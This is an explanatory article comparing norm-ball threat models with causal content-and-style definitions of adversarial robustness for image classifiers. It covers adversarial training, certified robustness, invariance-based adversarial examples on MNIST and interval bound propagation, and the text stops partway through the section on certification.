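# Norm-bounded perturbations versus changes to content and style in adversarial robustness

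## Two ways to say which changes should not matter

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and return one label from a fixed list. To test or train one, a researcher needs a rule for which alterations should not change the label. The usual rule is based on distance, and says the label should stay the same if the altered picture is close enough to the original, pixel by pixel. Researchers who work with causal models use a rule based on the source of the change instead. Under their rule, the label should stay the same however much the lighting, background or camera angle changes, provided the object in the picture does not. The two rules agree about many pictures, but where they disagree, a model can count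 as robust under one and fail under the other.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

In its original sense, an adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a model gets wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added noise too faint for a person to notice. GoogLeNet, the classifier they were testing, then labelled the picture a gibbon. Reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still reprint the image.

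The noise was not random. A classifier has a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is and that training drives down. For every number in the image, Goodfellow and his co-authors computed whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss, and then moved it by a fixed small step ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

In the panda example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", ε was 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The paper argues that such small changes are enough to fool a model because they add up across pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

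Researchers measure the size of a change by subtracting the original image from the altered one and taking a norm of the difference, δ. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists three common norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value.

The ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank the same changes quite differently. In a 28 × 28 image with pixel values from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink), blackening eight blank pixels is a change of 8 in ℓ0, about 2.8 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of 784 in ℓ0, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 0.1 in ℓ∞. The two changes are almost the same size in ℓ2, although the first adds a solid mark and the second a faint haze.

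The norm ball of radius ε around an image contains every image within distance ε of it under a chosen norm. The ball usually serves as the threat model, the statement of which changes an adversary may make. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a full threat model also covers what the attacker wants and knows. They found the rules remarkably uniform across more than fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives an image drawn from the data, may add any δ whose norm is at most ε, and wins if the classifier then makes an error. These rules are still in use. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), which deals with models that turn images and instructions into actions, calls the ℓ∞ version the "field-standard threat model".

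### Robust accuracy, adversarial training and certificates

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly at every point of the norm ball, meaning that f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where f is the classifier, x the original image and y its label. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). This lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

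Nobody can try every point in such a ball, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. This count is an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might succeed on some of those images. Salvatore and colleagues observe that even by this measure, which can overstate robustness, networks remain far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work.

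The main method for raising robust accuracy is adversarial training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes it as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average over training images of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner problem is to find the change inside the ball that increases the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the network's parameters θ so that the changed image still receives the label y. Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for a deep network. In practice, the attack repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that increases the loss, and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside.

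Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. One common method computes an outer bound on everything the network could output for inputs in the ball, then checks that the correct label scores highest for every output within that bound. If so, no attack within that radius, known or unknown, can change the prediction. An image that fails this check may still be safe, because the bound may be loose. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the true value lies between it and the attack-based figure.

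In all three cases, y is the label of the original image, applied to every other image in the ball. A certificate proves that the prediction is constant within the ball, but not that the true label is.

### Why distance stands in for human judgement

Goodfellow and colleagues first argued for an ℓ∞ bound from the precision of image files. A file that stores 8 bits per pixel discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below that level. This argument does not require anyone to look at the altered image. But the same paper used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, and file precision cannot justify a change that large. They argued instead that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty, so the case for the bound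 now depended on how people would label the image.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes that dependence explicit by introducing a labelling oracle O, a function that gives the true label of any input, or places it in a "garbage class" if it shows nothing on the list of classes. In practice, the oracle is a panel of people. With such an oracle, one could define an adversarial example without mentioning distance, as any input that someone has built so that the model's label differs from the true one, f(x) ≠ O(x).

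An attack may try many candidate images before settling on one, and adversarial training generates new ones throughout, far more than any panel could label. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes the norm ball as a way to avoid this labelling by copying the label of a known image to its unlabelled neighbours. This assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the ball, which Tramèr and colleagues write as O(x + δ) = O(x) for every δ inside the ball.

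How widely the assumption holds depends on the norm, and Goodfellow used distances between MNIST digits to argue for ℓ∞. He left out the 1s because many look like 7s. In ℓ2, the closest two digits of different classes were a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 farther, by 4.8, but it was still a 4. An ℓ2 bound large enough to allow this noise would therefore also allow some digits to be changed into another class. In ℓ∞, the noise moved the 4 by only 0.3, while the closest digits of different classes were 0.76 apart. An ℓ∞ bound limits the change to each pixel, which prevents an adversary from erasing or adding a stroke by changing a few pixels a lot. However, the comparison covers only digits in the dataset, and an adversary can create others.

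People who use the norm ball disagree about its purpose. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the idea that a change should be too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow calls that a misconception. He thinks the purpose is to test a classifier on as much of the input space as possible, so ε should be as large as it can be without changing the true class. An imperceptible change can hardly alter what a picture shows, but an ε that large leaves no room for error in judging where the class changes.

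The norm ball also doesn't describe what real attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a practical case in which an attacker needs a change that nobody can detect, and found none. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers put up with the changes. Goodfellow himself called the norm-ball game a toy, useful for basic research because it is clearly defined and hard to win.

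Mangal and colleagues still defend the norm ball. A proof needs a formally defined set of permitted changes, and they think nobody can define "means the same thing" for images in general. Using a second neural network to judge meaning does not help, since an adversary may fool both networks at once. This is a good argument for having some formal set, but it does not show that a ball in pixel space is the right one. Zhao calls the ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

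### Content and style as causes of an image

The causal rule is based on how the picture was produced, which a structural causal model describes. The model consists of variables and an equation for each one, which determines the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term that represents everything left out. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

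For images, the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a model with two groups of causes. The content C fixes the true label. The style S covers the remaining causes of the picture. Both go into the image, so that

X = g(C, S),

but the label Y depends on C alone. With handwritten digits, C is which digit the person wrote, and S includes the slant, the thickness of the pen and the position on the page. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the example of a child who has learned what an elephant is and can then pick one out in any light and any place. Lighting and location are causes of the scene, and someone can change them without removing the elephant.

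An intervention on style turns x = g(c, s) into x′ = g(c, s′). The content c stays the same, so the label does too, however far apart x and x′ are in pixel space. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) interpret the common practice of cropping, flipping or recolouring training images as rendering each scene again with the same content and a different style. Changing c to c′ can change the correct label, so the causal rule excludes such a change even if it barely alters the pixels.

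The causal rule preserves the label by construction, while the norm ball approach relies on the assumption that the label stays the same. But someone must decide what counts as content, and that depends on the task. A banana's colour is style for a program that sorts fruit by kind, but content for one that sorts bananas by ripeness. The function g is also seldom known, and the survey warns that the assumptions behind such models are hard to verify from data. So the causal rule needs human judgement too, but people exercise it once, when they divide the variables, rather than for every image.

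### How style comes to predict the label

Classifiers often learn to use style even when it has no effect on the label, because the two can be correlated in the data. Most photographs of cows show them on grass. Grass does not make an animal a cow, but a classifier that relies on grass will do well on such photographs, and ordinary training favours whatever predicts the label. *Causal Machine Learning* gives an example of what can go wrong, using a picture of cows at the seaside. A commercial image tagger's five most confident tags for it were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

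A correlation of this kind can arise from a hidden common cause. For instance, where the photographer stands influences both which animals are in front of the camera and what lies behind them. The correlation can also arise because content influences style, which von Kügelgen and colleagues allow in their model while ruling out the reverse. People photograph rings from close up and cathedrals from across the square, so the object helps determine the camera distance. The style variable does not affect the label in either case, so an intervention that moves a cow to a beach does not change its label.

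A spurious feature is a style variable that is correlated with the label in the data, or an input feature that carries that variable. If a model relies on a spurious feature such as the background, the causal rule directly counts this as a failure, since the background is among the things that may change. A small norm ball may never expose the failure, because turning a pasture into a beach changes most of the picture by a large amount, which puts the result well outside the radius.

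### Where the two rules disagree

Earlier papers criticized pixel distance as a measure of visual similarity. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in an ℓp norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples of both failures. A slight rotation can produce a large distance even though people barely notice it, and removing a few important edges can change what people see even when the distance is small.

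In causal terms, the norm ball does not test large changes that leave content intact. A car looks much the same in photographs taken at noon and at dusk, though nearly every pixel value differs greatly. Small changes that alter content are a worse problem, because robustness within the norm ball then requires the wrong answer. For example, a light pencil bar at the top of a handwritten 1 turns it into a 7. Few pixels change, and each changes only a little, so the new image can fall inside the ball under any of the three norms if ε is large enough to cover a pencil mark. A model that is robust at that radius must still classify the image as a 1. Mangal and colleagues defend the norm ball but grant that it would be unreasonable to expect a constant output when a noticeable change alters the meaning of the input.

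In the table, "small" means within ε of the original and "large" means more than ε away. A rule permits a change if the adversary may make it and the prediction must stay the same.

| Pixel change | Content | Example | Norm ball | Causal rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Intact | Faint grain in a photograph of a panda | Permits | Permits | Agree |
| Small | Altered | A light pencil bar turns a handwritten 1 into a 7 | Permits | Forbids | **Disagree** |
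| Large | Intact | The same parked car at noon and at dusk | Forbids | Permits | **Disagree** |
| Large | Altered | A photograph of a cat in place of one of a dog | Forbids | Forbids | Agree |

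## Why no single radius fits

The norm ball and the causal rule differ on small changes that alter content and on large changes that leave it intact. A classifier can err by keeping its label in the first case or changing it in the second. Tramèr and colleagues define both mistakes formally and argue that training for robustness within a norm ball cannot rule out both, whatever the radius.

### Sensitivity and invariance

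Take an image x that the classifier f labels correctly, so that f(x) = O(x) = y, where O is the labelling oracle. Let x* be an altered image within distance ε of x.

If f(x*) ≠ f(x), then x* is a sensitivity-based adversarial example. This is the familiar kind, such as the perturbed panda image that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon. The formal definition counts every change in prediction inside the ball as a mistake, on the usual assumption that the true label has not changed.

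If f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x), then x* is an invariance-based adversarial example. For example, a classifier might still output 1 after someone has turned the 1 into a 7. The definition also requires that O(x*) is not the garbage class ⊥, because a classifier that must name a digit has no correct answer for a scribble. Tramèr and colleagues added the limit ε on the size of the perturbation to an earlier version of the definition to exclude a trivial attack. Without this limit, an attacker given an 8 could return any unaltered digit of another class that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

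A classifier can avoid excessive sensitivity and still be excessively invariant. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input. No perturbation of any size can change its prediction, so it has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, but it misses every change of class.

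They also study a less extreme case, in which a classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, a point lies on. The classifier measures a point's length from only 490 of its coordinates, yet it scores nearly 100% on test data. In a sensitivity attack, the attacker slides a point around the outer sphere, moving its length into the ten ignored coordinates, until the classifier places it on the inner sphere. In an invariance attack, the attacker lengthens an inner point in the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier still places it on the inner one. Sensitivity attacks fail on the inner sphere and invariance attacks fail on the outer one, so a researcher who tried only one kind of attack would miss the errors on one of the spheres.

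### Too small or too large

The label-changing radius ε*(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that gives x a different true label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

Whether a ball of this size is useful depends on how the distance orders images. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images with the same label as x are closer to x than any image with a different label. This condition is very strict, because every handwritten 4, however slanted or thick, would have to be closer to every other 4 than to any 9. The ℓ2 distance fails it in Goodfellow's measurements, where harmless noise moved a 4 farther than the gap between the closest 4 and 9.

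Suppose the distance is misaligned at an image x with label y. Let x₂ be the nearest image of another class, at distance ε*(x) from x. Misalignment means that some image x₁ is farther from x than x₂ is but still has label y. The researcher must then choose a radius ε.

If ε ≤ ε*(x), the harmless change x₁ lies outside the ball. Robust training around x puts no constraint on the prediction there, so the model may get x₁ wrong. It need not, because it may have learned the right answer from other images. (At exactly ε = ε*(x), x₂ sits on the edge of the ball. The paper counts this with the smaller radii, although a ball that includes its edge already contains x₂.)

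If ε > ε*(x), then x₂ is inside the ball, and training pushes the model to label it y even though its true label is different. A model that is robust at x in the usual sense has to give x₂ this wrong label, which makes x₂ an invariance-based adversarial example. A radius that is too small does not require this mistake, but it leaves the model free to make others outside the ball.

### A brightness change and a patch

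A 32 × 32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening the whole picture by adding 0.1 to every value makes a change with an ℓ2 size of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. Now suppose that one 4 × 4 patch decides the label. Changing each of its 48 values by 0.5 makes a change with an ℓ2 size of 0.5 × √48, or 3.46.

| Change | True label | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
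|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to every value | Same | 5.54 | 0.1 |
| Change a decisive 4 × 4 patch by 0.5 | Different | 3.46 | 0.5 |

No ℓ2 ball around the original picture contains the brightened version without also containing the patched one, which it should exclude. A ball with a radius below 3.46 contains neither, one with a radius from 3.46 up to 5.54 contains only the patched picture, and one with a radius of 5.54 or more contains both. The patch could grow to 40 pixels and the patched picture would still be closer to the original than the brightened one is.

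The usual ℓ∞ ball for CIFAR-10 has a radius of 8/255, about 0.031, and contains neither change. A model can therefore have perfect robust accuracy at that radius and still fail when the picture gets a little brighter. The ℓ∞ norm does rank the two changes correctly, so a radius of 0.1 would include the brightening and exclude the other change. But that radius fails for other pairs of images. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of ℓ∞ size 16/255, about 0.063, that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. A ball large enough to contain the brightening also contains changes of that size.

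They give a similar case for ℓ2, also with ImageNet photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple required an ℓ2 change of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry required 22. Random noise of the same sizes was imperceptible. An ℓ2 ball around the goldfinch photograph therefore contains both the noisy image and the pineapple image, or neither. They expect the same problem in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

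### What an aligned distance would require

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a fully aligned distance, which would solve the problem, is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

The proof shows how to turn an aligned distance into a perfect classifier and vice versa. Given an aligned distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores one correctly labelled example of each class, ten images in the case of digits, and gives any new image the label of the closest stored example. If the new image is a 4, only the stored 4 shares its label, so alignment guarantees that the stored 4 is the closest and the classifier answers correctly. The same holds for every other digit, so the classifier never makes a mistake.

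Conversely, a perfect classifier would give us an aligned distance, defined as 0 between two images with the same label and 1 between two images with different labels. But this distance is useless as a shortcut, because any ball with a radius below 1 is the set of all images in one class, so being robust within it means labelling the whole class correctly.

The lemma is about perfect alignment over all inputs. It doesn't settle whether a replacement distance could make fewer ordering mistakes than ℓ2 or ℓ∞, which would be useful even if some mistakes remained.

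### The conflict lies in the objective

A classifier with f(x) = O(x) for every input has neither fault, because its prediction changes exactly when the true label does. The conflict arises because the usual objective compares every prediction in the ball with the label of the original image.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, separate two definitions of robust error that researchers had used under the same name. Write h for the classifier, c for the true labelling function and B(x) for the ball around x:

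constant in the ball: the probability that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x)

exact in the ball: the probability that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z)

The true labelling function has zero error under the exact version but can have the maximum error under the constant version. Their example is a parity function, which labels a string of bits by whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping a bit in any of those positions changes the true label, so under the constant version the true function has a robust error of 1 even with a radius of one bit. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers both versions when the ball covers the whole input space. The best classifier is then a constant function under the constant version, like the one Jacobsen and colleagues described, and the true labelling function under the exact version.

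Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version but acknowledge that it requires knowing the true labels of points outside the training set. Researchers adopted the norm ball to avoid that labelling.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) propose a smaller change to the usual definition. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference labeller, such as human vision, gives the altered image the same label as before. They assume that this labeller is Bayes optimal, meaning that no classifier makes fewer errors on the data distribution. Under that assumption, minimizing ordinary error plus any multiple of the new adversarial error produces a Bayes optimal classifier. Robustness therefore doesn't require giving up accuracy, and they call the apparent tradeoff an illusion created by the usual definition. The theorem allows any function as a classifier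 and averages over the full data distribution, so it doesn't guarantee that a real network trained on a finite dataset will reach that optimum. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang et al. (2022) make a related argument. They want a robust model's output to follow local changes in the label, a property they call local equivariance, whereas the usual definition requires the output to stay constant.

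Suggala and colleagues also show that the usual objective does no harm as long as almost no input has a point of another class within distance ε (in the notation used here, ε*(x) > ε for almost every x).

If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest image is both accurate and robust up to r. A point less than r from an image of a cat is more than r from every image of another class, so it is still classified as a cat. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, offer evidence that benchmarks meet this condition. The closest training images with different labels were 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance in CIFAR-10, where the usual ε is 0.031, and 0.737 apart in MNIST, where it is 0.1. They conclude that accuracy and robustness are compatible on these datasets and that the gap seen in practice comes from current training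 methods.

That is a good answer to the claim that robust models must be inaccurate on benchmarks, but it does not rule out invariance faults. The distance from x to a differently labelled image in the dataset is only an upper limit on ε*(x), since a smaller change that is absent from the dataset may also alter the label. On MNIST, people gave new labels to some digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by 0.3 in ℓ∞, less than half of 0.737. A classifier can therefore label every image in the dataset correctly, and be constant in the ball around each one, while missing real changes of class inside those balls.

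### Letting the radius vary

Since ε*(x) differs from image to image, the radius could differ too. Chowdhury and Urner (2021) argue for this in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, using very small examples. In one, the data consist of two equally common points that have different labels and are less than r apart. A classifier that labels both correctly has a robust error of 1 at radius r, because each point is within r of the other. A constant classifier has a robust error of only 1/2, so minimizing robust error favours it even though it is wrong half the time. They prove that a radius only slightly too large can have this effect even when the classes are cleanly separated.

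A radius can also suit some points but be too small for others. In another of their examples, one pair of differently labelled points is 0.2 apart and another pair is 1.1 apart. The close pair limits a shared radius to 0.1. A boundary that passes 0.1 from a point in the distant pair then counts as fully robust, although it could be much farther away.

*Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022) proposes replacing the single radius with a requirement that a classifier be constant around x as far out as the Bayes optimal classifier is. Nobody knows that classifier in practice, so the paper instead gives each training point a radius of c times its distance to the nearest training point with another label. If c is at most 1/2, balls around points with different labels never overlap. The paper proves that if every input has a definite label, nearest-neighbour classification on points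 drawn from these balls still approaches zero error as the data grow.

However, the rule relies on the same distances between dataset images that Yang and colleagues measured. With c = 1/2, it would give every MNIST training digit an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.37, but perturbations of size 0.3 were enough to change the true label of some digits. A smaller c would help, but the training data cannot show how small it has to be.

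Methods for deep networks usually estimate the radius from the network itself. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, started from a CIFAR-10 image of a bird that has images of deer, none of them in the training set, within 8/255 of it. Their method attacks each training image at its current radius, then raises the radius a little if the attack fails and lowers it if the attack succeeds. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 83.20% to 87.26%, while robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. The trade-off was less favourable on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 50.99% to 62.71% and robust accuracy at 4/255 also improved, but robust accuracy at 16/255 fell from 35.82% to 22.72%.

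The images that received small radii often looked ambiguous to Balaji and colleagues, which suggests that the method detects a real property of the images. But a successful attack shows only that the network changed its prediction. If the true label stayed the same, the network is too sensitive to the perturbation, and the method responds by shrinking the radius, so training requires less robustness on the image where the network failed.

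Later methods also set radii without consulting people. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses a fixed formula that gives larger radii to images the network already handles robustly. It also reports that MMA, an earlier method that uses the length of the shortest successful attack as the radius, did no better than standard adversarial training against strong attacks. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) ranks images by the direction of their perturbations relative to the data, then gives the top half the full radius and the rest zero.

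If a panel of people could state ε*(x) exactly for every image, setting each radius just below it would avoid training the model to give wrong answers. This would solve only half of the problem. In the patch example, the radius would be just under 3.46, so the ball would still exclude the brightened picture, which is at a distance of 5.54.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, let the shape of the region vary as well as its size. Their region around x contains every point that is closer to x than to any data point with a different label. They prove that a classifier can be constant on all these regions without losing accuracy, and that no equally accurate classifier can have larger regions everywhere. A nearest-neighbour method converges to this ideal as the number of examples increases, if the number of neighbours it uses grows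 faster than the logarithm of the number of examples.

The regions still depend on a distance, and the patch example remains a problem under ℓ2. The region around x can include both the patched picture and the brightened one if the data contain no pictures with the altered patch. If the data contain all such pictures, the region correctly excludes the patched picture but also wrongly excludes the brightened one, which is 5.54 away from x and only 3.46 away from a brightened copy with the altered patch.

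## Changing the true label within a fixed budget

If a norm ball extends past the distance at which the true label changes, a classifier that gives the same label throughout the ball must be wrong on some inputs. Only an experiment can show whether the balls in common use are that large. Jacobsen and colleagues ran one on MNIST because it was the only dataset on which researchers considered norm-ball robustness close to solved. Pixel distance is also more meaningful for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, than for photographs, so MNIST was where the norm ball was most likely to work.

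### A classifier that rounds its pixels

The simplest case is a classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before a neural network reads the image. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding barely reduces accuracy. It also makes the classifier very hard to attack in the usual way, because a blank pixel has to reach 0.5 before the network's input changes. Most perturbations with an ℓ∞ size below 0.5 therefore have no effect.

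An attacker can use the same rounding to hide a change of class from the network. If they draw the missing strokes of a 4 over a handwritten 1 in a grey of value 0.49, a person can see the 4, but after rounding, the network receives exactly the pixels of the original 1.

Robustness and insensitivity to content have the same cause in this classifier, but one can occur without the other. Jacobsen and colleagues compare them in a linear model with matrix A. The largest singular value of A limits how far a perturbation can move the output, while the null space of A contains the changes that don't move it. A designer could reduce the largest singular value without enlarging the null space. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained defences become insensitive to changes of class.

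### Building a digit of another class

The attack never consults the classifier. It looks for a small change that people will read as a different digit, on the expectation that most classifiers will keep the old label. The ℓ0 version, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, works like this:

1. Take a test image that both people and the classifier label correctly, such as an 8.
2. Make many altered copies of every training image that has a different label, by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, shearing it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. A slightly tilted 3 is still a 3, so each copy keeps its label.
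3. Pick the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the published example, this is a 3.
4. Subtract one image from the other, keep the pixels that differ by more than 0.5, and group them into a few regions with a clustering algorithm.
5. Apply every combination of regions to the 8, and use a generative network trained on digits to score how plausible each result is as a 3.

In the example, three regions gave eight combinations, and a single region was enough to turn the 8 into a 3. Another successful candidate included a region that only added unnecessary ink at the bottom. Choosing among the combinations halved the number of changed pixels on average. Over 1,000 digits, the attack changed a mean of 25.9 of the 784 pixels, or about 3%.

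The ℓ∞ version is simpler, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and there is no need to choose which pixels to change. The researchers decided beforehand which classes to aim for, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original was a 1. They aligned a training image t of that class with the original x, then moved every pixel towards t as far as the limit allowed:

x′ = x + clip(t − x, −0.3, 0.3)

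Here "clip" limits each pixel's difference to 0.3 in either direction. The new pixel is 0.3 where t has full ink and x has none, and 0.7 where x has full ink and t has none. The original strokes fade without disappearing, and the new ones appear in light grey.

The alignment step implicitly uses the causal rule, because it treats slant, position and size as style and uses a distance only to pick the closest result.

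### How people read the altered digits

Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. All forty gave the right label to the same 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% did for the other two.

Jacobsen and colleagues counted people as agreeing on an altered image if at least 70% of them gave it the same label. By this rule, 48 of the 100 ℓ0 images had a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 produced no agreement. For the ℓ∞ images, the counts were 14, 74 and 12. The success rates in their results table are higher, at 55% and 21%, probably because the table uses the most common label for each image. They also used the most common label to choose the images for testing classifiers.

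Tramèr and colleagues reported the same success rates in 2020 and added a larger ℓ∞ limit. They also altered digits by hand in a pixel editor to see how much the automated attack missed.

| Attack | Limit | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, ℓ0 | About 26 pixels on average | 55% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 88% |

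The automated attack missed most of the label changes that were possible at 0.4. Its failure on a digit doesn't show that the ball around that digit contains no change of class, so all of these percentages are lower bounds on how often a ball contains one. The label-changing radius ε*(x) was at most 0.4 for 88% of the digits that people edited by hand, and at most 0.3 for about a quarter of them.

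The jump between 0.3 and 0.4 makes sense given that pixel values range from 0 to 1. At 0.3, an attacker can darken a blank pixel to 0.3 and fade full ink to 0.7, which leaves a clear difference between old strokes and new ones. At 0.4, the values are 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5, the attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, so no classifier could be robust on two classes at once.

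### Which classifiers notice the change

The next test compared each classifier's prediction with the new label people had given, using only the images on which the attack had succeeded. A match means that the classifier detected the change of class. The results were clearest for the ℓ0 images.

| Classifier | Matches people's new label | Does its defence cover ℓ0 changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | No defence |
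| ABS, which fits a generative model to each digit class | 58% | Yes |
| Binary-ABS, the same with rounded pixels | 47% | Yes |
| ℓ0 defence using a sparse Fourier transform | 38% | Yes |
| Adversarial training in ℓ∞ | 56% | No |
| Adversarial training in ℓ2 | 27% | No |

All of these classifiers labelled about 99% of clean digits correctly, because features that survive large perturbations can still predict the label well on ordinary data. Measuring accuracy on an ordinary test set therefore does not reveal the problem.

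The last two rows need separate treatment because the ℓ0 attack falls outside what the two defences were built for. Adversarial training in ℓ∞ aims at stability against small changes to every pixel, while the ℓ0 attack makes large changes to a few. Jacobsen and colleagues mark these entries as not being attacks on the defences. The low score of 27% still shows that the network misses many changes of class, but it doesn't show that this happens within the ℓ∞ ball used in its training.

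The percentages are based on 55 images. The gap between 80% (44 correct answers) and 38% (21 correct answers) is unlikely to be due to chance. Sampling error is roughly 13 percentage points either way for each classifier, so the order of ABS and Binary-ABS is much less certain.

The comparison depends heavily on the figure for the undefended network, which changed between the two papers. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues reported 54%, slightly below ABS, so only some defences looked harmful. Tramèr and colleagues reported 80%, which puts every defence below the undefended network.

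The 2019 results for ℓ∞ are weak evidence about defences. They rest on 21 images at a limit of 0.3, which fell outside the threat models of the ℓ2 and ℓ0 defences. The network trained in ℓ2 got one image right, and the other five classifiers got every image wrong. Because the undefended classifier was one of those five, the comparison couldn't show whether robust training had made matters worse.

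To test this more directly, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against ℓ∞ perturbations of increasing size, up to 0.4, and evaluated them on the altered digits. Networks trained with larger radii matched people's new labels less often. This effect extended past the training radius, as a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3. Ordinary robustness tends to stop near the training radius, so a network can become insensitive to changes in the true label at distances where it has gained little protection.

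A separate group, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), found the same pattern in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They tested two copies of a small network on 100 of the handmade digits. The undefended copy matched people's labels on 80.0% of them, while the copy trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3 matched on 57.9%.

### A certified classifier

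An adversarially trained network might have failed on these digits because its training was imperfect. That can't explain a certified network's failure, because its prediction provably stays the same throughout the ball. Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). It was trained with CROWN-IBP, one of the strongest methods of its time for certifying large ℓ∞ radii.

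The "IBP" part stands for interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each unit in a network could take. For an image x and radius ε, every pixel starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns intervals with centres c and half-widths r into intervals with

centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| means W with every entry made positive. A unit that subtracts one pixel from another, for instance, gets a half-width of 0.8 if each pixel can vary by 0.4, because the two changes may push in the same direction. The method then applies the network's nonlinear functions to both ends of each interval and moves on to the next layer. At the end, it computes a lower bound on how far the correct label's score exceeds each of the others, and the image passes if all of these bounds are positive.

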